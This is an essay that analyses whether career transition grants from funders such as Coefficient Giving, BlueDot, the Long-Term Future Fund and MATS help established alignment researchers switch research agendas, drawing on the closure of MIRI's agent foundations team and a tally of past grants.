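# Career transition grants and the redirection of specialized alignment researchers

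## Transition grants and the researchers they might move

A career transition grant supports an individual for a limited period while they prepare for a new line of work or test one. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, people usually picture the recipient as a software engineer or recent graduate who wants to join the field. A grant could also support a researcher who has spent years on one approach to alignment and come to doubt that it will work. Leaving that approach would mean months without results, and perhaps without a salary, but a personal grant might make it feasible.

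Nobody yet knows which approaches to alignment will succeed, so there is reason to want experienced researchers to be able to switch approaches when they think they should. Funders mostly describe their schemes as ways into the field, and these may or may not help people who already work in it.

### What ties a researcher to an agenda

A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods within alignment. In one agenda, interpretability, researchers try to work out which internal computations produce a trained neural network's behaviour. They do this by writing code and running experiments. Typically they record the activity inside the network, guess what some pattern of activity represents, and then alter the pattern to see whether the output changes as predicted. The daily work is very different in agent foundations, another agenda. Its researchers write definitions and proofs,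 using mathematics such as decision theory, logic and learning theory to ask what it means for an idealised agent to have goals, to hold beliefs about a world that contains it, or to accept correction.

Years of work on one alignment agenda give a researcher skills that are most useful in that agenda. Building excellent tools for probing a model's internals, for example, does not teach someone to prove theorems about learning agents. A specialist is a researcher whose skills, record and reputation are mainly in one alignment agenda.

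Reputation is the less obvious tie, and one grant decision shows how it forms. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years a source of small grants to alignment researchers, gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 towards the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme close to agent foundations. The grant covered half of a two-year stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, paid the other half. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's account of its grants over the preceding sixteen months, includes the reasoning of Oliver Habryka, the manager who evaluated this one. Habryka had engaged relatively little with the core of the work and had found nobody who could explain it straightforwardly, so he relied on positive references and Kosoy's contributions to other discussions online. People who can read dense technical work can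 most easily vouch for it, and they tend to work in related areas. A theorist who took up interpretability would have to earn a good part of that trust again from different people.

A researcher can keep some of a funder's confidence after changing topics. From 2020 onwards, the same fund supported Alexander Turner's work on why AI systems might seek power, on avoiding side effects, on steering vectors (vectors added to a model's internal activity to change its output) and on shard theory, an account of how training forms values in a learner. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with the direction of most of this research, but still counted the grants among the fund's best of recent years because he thought Turner had done high-quality work within each direction. A funder who backs the person rather than the topic removes one obstacle to changing topics. This was one evaluator's view of one researcher,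 though, and Turner already had a public record by the time of the largest grant, a one-year stipend of $220,000.

A researcher's switching cost is everything they give up by changing direction: income, time spent relearning, papers they would have written in the meantime, standing among colleagues, and job security. A grant replaces income and gives the researcher time to relearn. People disagree about whether a single, time-limited grant helps with the other losses.

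### Entry, redirection and continuation

The same six-month grant, paid to people of similar ability, can have quite different effects on the field depending on how they use it. A newcomer can use it for entry, coming into alignment from study or another occupation. A specialist can use it for redirection, moving from one alignment agenda to another. A researcher whose job or grant has run out can use it for continuation, keeping the same work going until the next post. Money that carries a researcher through such a gap is usually called bridge funding. The term applies whatever the research topic, so a specialist between jobs could change agendas while living on bridge funding.

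A physicist with a new doctorate who spends six months learning machine learning and trying out interpretability projects is a case of entry. It is easy to mistake for redirection because the physicist is an expert who gives up standing and has to retrain, but that standing is in physics, and no alignment agenda loses a worker. The physicist's success is not evidence that anyone already working on interpretability could have left it.

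An example of redirection is an interpretability researcher who concludes that interpretability methods will not keep up with the most capable systems and wants a year to learn agent foundations. This researcher may lose more than the physicist, although the move can look smaller because the researcher stays in the same field and may keep the same friends and funders. The physicist had just finished a doctorate and was about to look for a first job anyway, while the interpretability researcher gives up seniority and the references that go with it, and is for a while a beginner among people who know the old work only by name.

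When a theorist loses a post and lives on a grant while carrying on with the same proofs, the grant funds continuation. It may be excellent value, and may even save an agenda that only a handful of people understand, but it has not moved anybody. Kosoy's grant is close to this case, though it topped up a salary rather than filling a gap between posts.

A funder could record all three as six-month stipends for independent alignment research, and someone counting the entries would learn little about redirection. Telling the cases apart requires comparing what each person worked on before and after the grant, and even then the answer depends on how finely one divides the field. Turner's move from theorems about power-seeking to experiments on the internals of language models was a large change of method, but a reader could also see it as one long inquiry into what goals AI systems develop. A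 theorist who accepts money to continue the same work may also decide to try something else, since nobody assigns the work.

### Grants from Coefficient Giving and BlueDot

The broadest scheme is *Career development and transition funding* from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The scheme began in 2020, chiefly to support graduate study, and later expanded to include people further along in their careers. It now covers graduate degrees, unpaid internships, independent study, postdoctoral posts, professional certificates and periods of exploration, for applicants in any country and at any career stage. Its scope extends beyond alignment to other careers that could reduce global catastrophic risks, with a special interest in risks from AI and biology.

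A specialist can apply under these rules, since Coefficient Giving expressly accepts people who already pursue such careers. But of the nine example applicants it says it would consider, none is an alignment researcher who wants to leave one agenda for another. The examples include the physicist above, a management consultant, a former senior engineer from an AI company, and a professor of machine learning who wants a one-year sabbatical to explore AI safety.

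One criterion could still help such a person. Coefficient Giving wants its money to make a difference, and it considers this test met if the candidate cannot find enough funding elsewhere or if the available funding carries significant restrictions, for instance on research focus. A doctoral student who has lost faith in interpretability, but whose stipend pays only for that work, would seem to fit the second description. A well-paid specialist at an AI company might fit the first only after resigning. Recipients must also report other income during the grant, and Coefficient Giving may then change the grant's amount or length.

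Applying takes little paperwork. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget and a CV, and answer some further questions. Coefficient Giving aims to answer within six weeks. In May 2026 it announced that for several weeks it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that runs AI safety courses, but make the final decisions itself.

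Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* reports $7,486,651 in grants from 2022 to 2025. Coefficient Giving helps direct the foundation's money. Good Ventures last updated the figure in June 2025, so it does not cover the rest of that year. The total is modest, at roughly $2 million a year for careers in biosecurity and policy as well as alignment.

BlueDot's own scheme is younger and has grown quickly. In March 2026, BlueDot was still designing it under the name *The Bridge* (unrelated to bridge funding), as selective grants for people ready to leave their current career. By November, BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* had paid out or promised $5.3 million across 84 grants, a mean of about $63,000. Each grant runs from $20,000 to $200,000. Rapid Grants cover smaller requests of up to $20,000. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 1,359 of these, totaling $4.3 million, or a little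 over $3,000 each. Both totals include work on biological risks, and neither separates newcomers from people who already had an alignment agenda.

BlueDot decides in about two weeks and attaches more conditions than Coefficient Giving does. Recipients must work on the transition full-time and may not hold even a part-time job alongside it. They send brief weekly progress updates, have regular check-ins, and submit a report at the end. Recipients who take a full-time role return any unspent money. BlueDot generally will not pay for a master's degree or a doctorate, and it cannot send money to some countries, including China, India and Russia.

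The full-time rule is the hardest one for a specialist who already has a job. The researcher can't test a new agenda two days a week while keeping the old post, and so has to resign or arrange leave before finding out whether the new work suits them. BlueDot also looks for evidence that applicants are already moving, such as recent research or writing. An employed interpretability researcher may have had no free time to produce any in another agenda, although BlueDot does accept strong analogous work. Returning unspent money is easier for such a person, and it makes the grant something like insurance for as long as the search lasts.

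BlueDot describes the grants as funding to move into AI safety or biosecurity. Its rules do not exclude people already in AI safety. Several permitted uses, such as testing an uncertain path or fixing a specific skills gap, would suit a change of research agenda, but applicants would have to argue this without being prompted.

The two funders also differ over additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the grant. Coefficient Giving may turn down a promising candidate who has equivalent support from elsewhere. BlueDot asks what its money would change, and accepts an earlier start or a more ambitious plan as an answer. By that standard, a grant can succeed even if the recipient would have made the same move some months later without it.

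### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successors

Until 2026, many independent alignment researchers would have applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It ran from 2017 as part of EA Funds, a grantmaking project within the effective altruism movement, and funded individuals as readily as organisations. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000, and accepted half of the applications that passed an initial screening, according to Bergal and colleagues. Some of this money went to work other than alignment, and some went to organisations.

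The fund had no separate category for career changes. Researchers asked for a stipend and described the work. To set Turner's stipend, Habryka started with what Turner could earn in industry and subtracted 30 percent. Habryka also thought that self-employed people needed about 20 to 40 percent more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. On those figures, a specialist who went independent would take a manageable pay cut. But in mid-2023 the fund was short of money and put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40 percent of the grants that had cleared its bar, so a researcher could be approved in principle and still not be paid.

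The fund has now closed. Parikh, who had led it, announced the decision in August in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He gave several reasons: he and the other managers had work they considered more valuable, other grantmakers had since set up large programmes, including career transition grants, and some of the grants he was keenest on, such as those to individuals, had caused legal difficulty for the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money goes to existing applications and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka started where several donors fund applications together. The platform accepts individuals and expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold further rounds about every three months.

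The other $0.9 million or so is seed money for a successor at EA Funds, the *Transformative AI Fund*. The fund typically grants $10,000 to $150,000, takes applications from individuals at any time, and lists researcher training among the things it supports. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026), who heads the fund, credits the LTFF with more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million over its lifetime. Lundin argues that the field now has plenty of ways to develop people but too few organisations to employ them, and wants above all to help founders get started. A specialist who needs a year to read and retrain can still apply, but the fund's priority is now people with plans for new projects.

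### Retraining fellowships and the MATS Residency

Recipients of a transition grant make their own plans and have to find colleagues and advice mostly alone. A retraining fellowship is a fixed-length programme that provides a stipend and mentoring in a new field or method. The best-known in alignment is run by MATS, a nonprofit that pairs fellows with established researchers. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* describes its next winter round, which lasts twelve weeks from 19 January, mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows get $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and a computing budget, and work under a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or a research group such as Redwood Research. Afterwards they can apply for another six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and over 80 percent of applicants succeed. Winter applications have closed, and applications for a summer round on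 similar terms open on 17 December 2026.

For a specialist, one clear advantage of this over cash is that the mentor already works on the new agenda and can supply the working knowledge that papers leave out and, in time, a reference. The drawbacks are that the fellow has to fit into the mentor's line of research and that an experienced researcher would live on a student's income for three months. MATS also measures its success partly by the share of alumni who work in AI safety, which is 75 percent among those who finished before 2026. A specialist who came to change agenda would count towards that figure whether or not they stayed with the new one.

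BlueDot plans a shorter program, the Deep Field Fellowship, for February and March 2027. The fellowship, which BlueDot's *Programs* describes as years of context in eight weeks, brings people to San Francisco full-time and covers flights, housing and food. It is open to newcomers and to people who know one part of the field and want to see the whole. It could help a specialist choose a new research area, though eight weeks is little time to master one.

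MATS has gone furthest towards explicitly inviting specialists. It is now selecting the first members of a Residency for experienced researchers. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes three tracks, one of which is open to people already in AI safety who want to "substantively shift their focus". The offer resembles a job more than a grant. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, residents receive $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months, with health insurance, retirement benefits, paid leave and computing without a preset cap. The monthly pay is between two and four times the fellowship's stipend, which directly addresses the worry about income, and two years is long enough to build some record in a new agenda.

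Redirection is only one purpose of the track, called Bridge. MATS aims it first at professors, policy experts and industry researchers who are entering AI safety from outside. It is also for people whose next post is delayed by visa problems or hiring cycles, some of whom will continue their existing work. On the application form, according to MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*, applicants from other fields must explain what expertise they bring, while those already in AI safety must explain how time and support would help them "deepen" their research. A specialist who wants to abandon their current research must therefore answer a question written for people who want to take theirs further. Every applicant must also state what they would do without a place, which could in time give MATS some evidence on additionality. The Residency takes at most 30 people a year across all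 three tracks, and the first of them start in early 2027.

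## The case that grants free specialists to change direction

Some alignment specialists may stay with their current agenda only because switching would mean a few months without pay or results. If so, a grant of six months' or a year's pay should free them to switch.

Grants can free specialists to change direction only if some of them want to work on something else, a temporary cost is stopping them, and money can cover that cost.

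The first premise is plausible because researchers do lose faith in approaches they have spent years on. For most of its 24-year history, MIRI worked on how to build AI systems far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. By the end of 2024, it had concluded that this research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone far too slowly to prevent one, and it had turned mainly to policy and public communication (MIRI, 2024). The Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, spent seven years at MIRI before deciding that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and that he now doubts anybody is. His profile on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, lists his current work as human intelligence enhancement (*Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*). Both went further than redirection, since they mostly or entirely left technical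 alignment. Nobody seems to have counted the specialists who similarly doubt their own agenda but stay in it.

Funders make much the same argument about people outside the field. In its early plans for transition grants, BlueDot wrote that the field's biggest bottleneck was "getting the right people to go all-in", rather than ideas or funding. Grants can still help with this, because a person may be unable to cover six months of living costs even when the field as a whole has plenty of money.

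BlueDot made its argument with career changers in mind. Extending it to specialists requires the added premise that a researcher who stays in an agenda they no longer believe in is not all-in either, which seems fair. The benefit of freeing such a researcher may be larger, because they already know the field's problems and the arguments over them, and have finished research before.

### When a grant changes the decision

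Three amounts determine whether a grant makes a difference. *V* is what the researcher expects to gain from the new direction, over and above what the old one would bring. It includes later earnings but also the worth, to them, of doing research they believe in, so putting a dollar figure on it takes some imagination. *C* is the switching cost, and *G* is the grant. Suppose the funder pays *G* only to a researcher who moves. The researcher then moves if

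*V* + *G* > *C*

Without a grant, the researcher moves if *V* > *C*. The grant therefore changes the decision only when *C* − *V*, the amount by which the cost exceeds the gain, is between zero and *G*. If it is below zero, the researcher would have moved anyway, and if it is above *G*, the researcher stays even with the grant.

The four cases below are illustrations with invented figures, except that the grants of $63,000 and $200,000 match BlueDot's average and its maximum.

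| Invented case | *C* | *V* | *C* − *V* | *G* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant newcomer | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $63,000 | Moves because of the grant |
| Keen newcomer | $40,000 | $60,000 | −$20,000 | $63,000 | Moves with or without it |
| Employed specialist | $287,500 | $60,000 | $227,500 | $200,000 | Stays |
| Specialist who has lost a post | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $63,000 | Moves, if the grant is only for moving |

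The hesitant newcomer would have moved for anything over $20,000, so the funder pays about $43,000 more than it needed to. The keen newcomer takes the money and does what they were going to do anyway, perhaps sooner or in more comfort. The problem of additionality is working out how many real recipients are like this. An outsider would struggle to tell the two newcomers apart. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) includes a real grant of about this size, $60,000 to Adam Shimi for a year of independent alignment research, to help with a move from theoretical computer science. The amount and purpose of the grant don't show which newcomer Shimi resembled.

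The employed specialist earns $250,000 a year and needs nine months to become useful in the new agenda, which costs $187,500 in pay. This person values the lost standing at another $100,000. After subtracting a gain of $60,000, a grant would have to cover $227,500. BlueDot's largest grant, $200,000, is $27,500 too small, and its average grant, $63,000, is $164,500 too small. If only the salary were different, the average grant would be enough for a specialist earning less than about $31,000 a year, and the largest for one earning less than about $213,000.

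Replacing the salary in full would not be enough either. A place in the MATS Residency that matched this specialist's old pay would still leave them $40,000 short, because they value their standing at more than they expect to gain, though the Residency might also add some standing. All of this depends on invented figures, and measurements of how scientists respond to money are a better guide to the size of *C*.

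If the same specialist loses the post, the salary is gone whichever agenda they choose next, so by moving they lose only the $100,000 in standing. The average grant, which was far too small while they had a job, now more than covers the difference between that loss and the gain from moving. The opportunity may not last long. If an employer in the old agenda offers another $250,000 job three weeks later, turning it down would cost as much as resigning would have.

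This case also shows that the rule assumes the researcher gets the grant only by moving. If the funder would pay the same stipend for continuing the old research, the researcher has *G* either way. They compare *V* + *G* − *C* with *G*, the grant cancels out, and they move only if *V* > *C*, as they would have without it. Bridge funding often takes this form. It gives the researcher time to search but does not make a new agenda more attractive than the old one. They can read, talk to people working on other agendas and turn down the first job offer, and they may find out that *V* is higher or lower than they thought.

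The rule also leaves out cash. A researcher may be sure that the gain will exceed the cost over ten years and still be unable to pay for the first nine months, because banks don't lend for a move into agent foundations. Some keen newcomers who would move without a grant, according to the rule, can't do so until somebody pays their rent. This makes grants more useful than the rule implies, but mainly for people without savings, and a specialist on $250,000 a year can probably save.

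So a standard grant frees specialists to change direction mainly when they are poorly paid or between jobs. Doctoral students and junior staff at small nonprofits are poorly paid and usually have less professional standing to lose. The grants now on offer are too small to persuade well-paid staff at AI companies to leave unless they already lean heavily towards it.

### Grants as insurance and as permission to try

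The arithmetic so far assumes a known gain, but a specialist cannot know how well they will do in an agenda they have never worked in. Suppose the employed specialist's $60,000 gain is an average, with a one-in-five chance that the new agenda suits them and is worth $300,000, and a four-in-five chance that it is worth nothing. Resigning to find out costs the full $287,500.

Suppose instead that the employer allows three months' unpaid leave, that this is long enough to find out whether the move would work, and that returning after so short an absence doesn't hurt a researcher's standing. The trial then costs the specialist $62,500 in pay. If it goes well, completing the move costs another $125,000 in pay and the $100,000 in standing but brings a gain of $300,000, which leaves the specialist $75,000 better off. A one-in-five chance of $75,000 is worth $15,000, so the trial costs $47,500 more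 than it is worth to them. BlueDot's average grant would cover that difference, though not nearly the cost of the whole move.

Funders should find this attractive. At $47,500 each, five trials cost $237,500 and produce, on average, one specialist who moves and is glad they did. Paying people to resign and commit immediately would cost $227,500 each, and four out of five would find they had made the wrong move, so each successful move would cost more than $1.1 million.

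These results depend heavily on the leave. A specialist who has to resign for a trial loses the salary and much of the standing before learning anything. Three months may also be too short for some agendas. Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher who mentors for MATS, expects fellows to arrive able to read and write mathematical proofs and with some fluency in probability theory and expected utility theory, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*. He would also like them to know updateless decision theory, on which an agent should choose among whole policies rather than single acts. An interpretability researcher who last wrote a proof as an undergraduate could easily spend the three months learning these prerequisites.

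A trial is risky even when the odds are good, and most people mind losing $60,000 of savings more than they would enjoy gaining the same amount. A grant can therefore work as insurance. A researcher has only one career, but a funder with dozens of recipients can expect some of the moves to fail and still be satisfied with the overall result. By covering the loss, the funder lets a cautious researcher take a risk that was already worth taking on average.

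Ordinary insurance pays out only after something has gone wrong. A grant is an expensive form of insurance because the funder pays it at the start and recipients usually keep it even if their move goes well. BlueDot's rule on returning unspent money brings its grants closer to ordinary insurance, because someone who finds a post after two months costs the funder little, while someone who finds nothing can use the whole sum. The grants also share a usual drawback of insurance, which is that a person with ten months of income left has less reason to find a post quickly.

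The grant also protects only income. For a well-paid specialist, an employer's promise to hold the post open could be worth more.

Even a small grant can help a researcher justify a change of direction. A researcher who spends six months reading outside their own area has nothing to show for it at first, and may find that awkward to explain to colleagues or even to themselves. An award from a respected funder lets them say that someone examined the plan and thought it worth trying.

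There is some support for the idea that researchers lack this permission. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) tried to create a place for slower thinking about the foundations of alignment. In *AFFINE*, a retrospective on that attempt, its organisers argue that funders and colleagues reward work that others can quickly understand, and that most programmes for newcomers aim for results within months. They say the only dependable way to produce results that fast, in a field that has not settled its basic questions, is to adopt somebody else's framing too early. Their argument is about newcomers, whom they think these incentives push towards easier and less important problems. Specialists presumably feel similar pressure, because their next funder will look at recent output and changing agendas interrupts it.

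A grant relieves that pressure only if its terms allow time for reading and failed attempts. A year's stipend on those terms lets a specialist try a new direction, but requiring a paper by the sixth month encourages safe work. Advice from trusted colleagues can matter as much as the grant's terms, and they may advise the specialist to stay in their current field.

### The closure of MIRI's agent foundations team

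In 2024 several experienced theorists lost their jobs at the same time. Under the decision rule, this is when a grant is most likely to get a specialist to change direction.

MIRI had been scaling back its alignment research since late 2020. Its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had set up and sponsored the team within MIRI, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders decided against giving the team a different focus. They also decided against making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which one charity receives and administers money for a project that runs itself.

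Lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, after spending $5.6 million that year. It could have paid a handful of theorists to retrain if it had thought that a good use of funds. MIRI thanked the team warmly and called some of its work stellar, but neither the newsletter nor Demski's later account of the search for funding mentions severance pay or money for retraining. MIRI may still have provided some. It is known to have considered hosting the group with separately raised funds, but chose not to.

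In August 2024, Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, followed by grant applications and a job search. He was now mostly taking a break from worrying about money so that he could think about research again. His account is good evidence for the second premise of the case for grants, that a gap in income does real harm. The harm included lost research time, and it began months before his salary stopped.

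Meanwhile Demski set up an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pay a creator every month. He did not expect it to become his main source of income, though he would have preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. Readers urged him to offer more expensive tiers, and one pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest tier to make a salary. Matching one average BlueDot grant would take 105 people paying $50 a month for a year.

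The money was for Demski to continue the same agenda. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that continuing roughly the same work seemed better than pivoting, and he expected to follow their advice. His main programme concerns what he calls tiling, the conditions under which an agent that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve some property, such as a safety constraint. An agent will keep a constraint through such changes only if it has reason to trust the agent that results, so tiling is also a way to study when one intelligence can trust another. Years of secretive research at MIRI had left Demski feeling somewhat burned out, however, and he did plan to change how he worked by publishing more and opening his research calls to the public.

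He was still looking in the autumn, and had agreed to mentor without pay at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. In *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024), the call for applicants, he wrote that he knew of no one else still working on tiling. He thought timelines were part of the reason, since the results were still very theoretical and he saw a long way to go before they could offer concrete, non-obvious advice about real systems.

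Demski eventually obtained grants and donations during 2025 that covered 2025 and 2026, and in January 2026 he began raising money for 2027, as he reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026). Donors had funded his "continued research", in his words, and he carried on with it. One paper, drafted in 2024, treated self-modification as a special class of action with known and certain effects. The next dropped that assumption and gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. He also wrote up some ideas closer to machine learning and found someone interested in trying experiments based on them.

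Demski is now a research scientist at AFFINE and a MATS mentor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $165,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for AFFINE's technical research, and a copy of the fund's grant list on Longterm Wiki includes another $79,000 for the organisation's work on algorithm design. These sums were for AFFINE and do not show what Demski earns, but they suggest that agent foundations has found a new institutional home.

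Less is known about the other theorists. Sam Eisenstat, who also worked on agent foundations at MIRI, seems to have stayed with theory too. He has since developed a mathematical theory of how concepts form, which *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains. Benson-Tilsen did change direction, but he left alignment research altogether, possibly before the team closed.

### Bridge funding that keeps an agenda alive

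Demski's story fits the objection that bridge funding can preserve an agenda as easily as change it. He had lost his salary and had months to reconsider, but the money ended up paying for more work on the same problem. If Yudkowsky and Soares were right about the work's prospects, the funding kept a capable theorist on an approach that would not produce results in time.

Supporters of transition grants can reply that Demski never asked to leave. Their case concerns specialists who want to move and cannot afford to, and the people whose judgement he sought told him to stay. No one offered him a grant that depended on changing agenda. He received money for continuing, so by the rule above it gave him no financial reason to go. His experience is little evidence of what a grant for moving would have done for a theorist who had lost faith in theory.

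That reply is sound, but it concedes something. The people on MIRI's team no longer had salaries to lose, and their employer had just told them that it doubted the work would succeed in time. If specialists commonly want to change agenda and lack only the means, we would expect at least one of them to take up another agenda within alignment. The closest example in the public record is Demski's experiments at the edge of machine learning, which grew out of his existing research. This counts only slightly against the case, because the team was small and little is known about most of its members.

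A better argument for the money Demski received is that bridge funding for one researcher can make redirection possible for another. An interpretability researcher who wants to learn agent foundations has to find someone who already does it, and as far as Demski knew, he was the only person working on tiling in late 2024. In the spring of 2025 he supervised four people through AI Safety Camp, two of whom became co-authors of his paper on trust, and he has since taken applicants through MATS. Had he gone to work on something else, a specialist who later wanted to move into tiling would have had only old papers to learn from. There is no sign yet, though, that an established alignment specialist has made that move.

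How valuable this is depends on the agenda. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. Sabien is sympathetic to the team and was judging its past work, so his praise is compatible with the leadership's view that further work would come too late. A funder deciding whether to keep such an agenda going has to form its own opinion of the research, even if it funds the person rather than a project.

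A funder that wants specialists to move can also change its terms by paying one stipend for continuing and a larger one for changing agenda. Only the difference between the two stipends affects the choice, so that difference replaces *G* in the rule. If continuing pays $60,000 and changing pays $100,000, the incentive to change is only $40,000, although the funder may spend $100,000. Paying nothing for continuing would raise the incentive to the full $100,000, but a researcher in Demski's position would then have to choose between changing agenda and having no income. Some would move without believing in the new work, which would defeat the purpose of freeing people to follow their own judgement.

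## The case that grants mainly pay for newcomers to enter

Demski's donors paid him to continue his existing work, and he did. A sceptic can say that this is typical, and that funders give transition money to people who are new to alignment while specialists who win personal grants spend them on work they were already doing. If so, a grant might in theory free a specialist to change direction, but hardly anybody offers one for that purpose.

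The closest match to an alignment specialist changing agendas among Coefficient Giving's nine example applicants is a computational biologist, trained in an unrelated part of the subject, who wants four months to learn about DNA synthesis screening (checking orders for custom-made DNA for dangerous sequences). Like an interpretability researcher taking up agent foundations, the biologist would learn a new area within the same broad science. But the biologist's earlier research had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the grant would still pay for a newcomer to enter work on catastrophic risk.

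The four past recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles also came from outside the field. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft, and Bryce Cai had co-founded a biotechnology start-up. Robi Rahman came from chemical engineering and Cecil Abungu from constitutional law. Only Souly now does technical alignment research, testing models for signs of misalignment at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Cai builds biosecurity evaluations, Rahman works on technical governance at MIRI, and Abungu studies law and AI.

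The four profiles are partly advertising because they appear on a page that invites applications, and a funder will naturally pick people whose lives visibly changed. People already in the field may apply, but Coefficient Giving asks candidates how the money will help them "enter or transition into" a suitable career path, which a specialist already has.

### Sorting 29 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

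The Long-Term Future Fund published far more about its recipients before it closed. Its reports are no longer current, but they allow a rough count of recipients by background.

The count below covers 29 grants that supported an individual's own research or training in technical alignment. It includes all seven such grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, describes another eight that Evan Hubinger, Asya Bergal and Adam Gleave evaluated. Two more are the grants to Turner and Kosoy that Habryka explained in April 2023. The other twelve are the grants of $60,000 or more that Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list in their report on the eleven months to March 2024. The count excludes organisations, projects with paid contractors, governance, forecasting, and research on how people reason.

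A recipient counts as a newcomer if the grant paid for a move into the field, a degree or introductory work, and the fund mentioned little or no earlier alignment research. A junior researcher had already begun alignment research, often as a student or a MATS fellow, but had no established record in one agenda. A specialist had such a record, and counts as changing agenda if the main question or method of the proposed work was clearly different. A grant counts as unclear if its public description has too little information to classify it.

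| Starting point | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 11 | $730,000 |
| Junior researcher already in alignment | 5 | $263,000 |
| Specialist continuing | 6 | $445,000 |
| Specialist changing agenda | 2 | $295,000 |
| Unclear | 5 | $338,000 |

The 29 grants went to at most 24 people, because several people received more than one. Newcomers are the largest group, but specialists received slightly more money, at $740,000. The claim that grants mainly pay for entry is therefore too strong for this fund, at least in this sample. The sample favours specialists, because it includes only the larger grants from the last report, and established researchers tend to get those. Many of the smaller grants went to beginners, such as $1,000 to Abhijit Narayan for a course of study. At least 15 of all the grants in that report supported people continuing or extending their MATS work.

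The sceptic's other claim is better supported. At most two of the specialists' eight grants paid for redirection, and both are debatable. Even if all five unclear grants were also redirections, the total would be seven, still fewer than the number of newcomers.

John Wentworth is the clearest example of a specialist who continued in his field. In 2021 the fund gave him $35,000 for independent work on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that trained AI systems tend to form many of the same concepts as people because those concepts reflect real structure in the world. Four of the fund's six managers gave the proposal the highest possible score. Later that year a private donor, on the fund's recommendation, gave him $50,000 for general research. In January 2024 he received $200,000 for another year of work on natural abstractions.

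Thomas Kwa's case is harder to classify. In October 2023 the fund paid him $14,880 for a completed study of Goodhart effects, which occur when someone optimises a measure so hard that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. Two months later it gave him $75,000 for six months of work on interpretability and on control, which is research on limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it works against its overseers. The topic clearly changed, and the table lists the grant as redirection. But one theoretical study hardly makes someone a specialist, and part of the new project was a proof about the accuracy of a very small neural network, which would have used some of the same skills. The other grant in that row, Turner's $220,000, is just as debatable, so a strict reader could count no redirections at all.

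Adam Shimi is a different kind of borderline case. He counts as a newcomer because his $60,000 grant in 2021 was for moving from theoretical computer science, and he had finished a doctorate on distributed computing the year before. By the time of the grant, however, he had been working for months with Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, and had published a review of research on what it means for a system to pursue goals. Gleave, who evaluated the grant, added that Shimi was struggling to find a post at an organisation during the pandemic, which makes the grant partly bridge funding. When Shimi received another $17,355 late in 2021, he was already an alignment researcher, so he is listed in the table as a junior one for that grant. Moving his first grant to the junior group as well would leave ten newcomers and six junior researchers.

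### Recipients in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can repeat this exercise for BlueDot's transition grants, the newest and fastest-growing scheme, because BlueDot gives a total for its 84 grants but does not list the recipients or say what they did before.

In an earlier version of the scheme's terms, BlueDot described eligible applicants as course participants, alumni, facilitators and active members of its community. Its courses introduce people to the field, so many eligible applicants must have been newcomers, although a facilitator could be an experienced researcher. BlueDot has since opened the grants to people who have never taken a course. When it expanded its smaller Rapid Grants programme, it reported that the first 77 grants, worth a little over $50,000 in total, had gone mostly to course participants and facilitators doing technical research. Most paid for computing, typically a few hundred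 dollars each, which helps someone run an experiment but doesn't support a career change.

Manifund publishes individual proposals, so readers can see how applicants describe themselves. Longterm Wiki's *3 Months Career Transition into AI Safety Research & Software Engineering* (2026), a copy of a Manifund record, lists a $32,000 grant to Sean Peters, dated September 2025, for a three-month move into AI safety. Peters wanted to combine AI control with evaluations that measure how long a task a model can complete. A more recent proposal comes from a first-year Oxford student of philosophy, politics and economics, who wants six months' support to study alignment alongside the degree and calls the project "a direct bet on talent entering the AI safety field". A grant adviser has recommended the proposal, but that does not establish that anyone has funded it.

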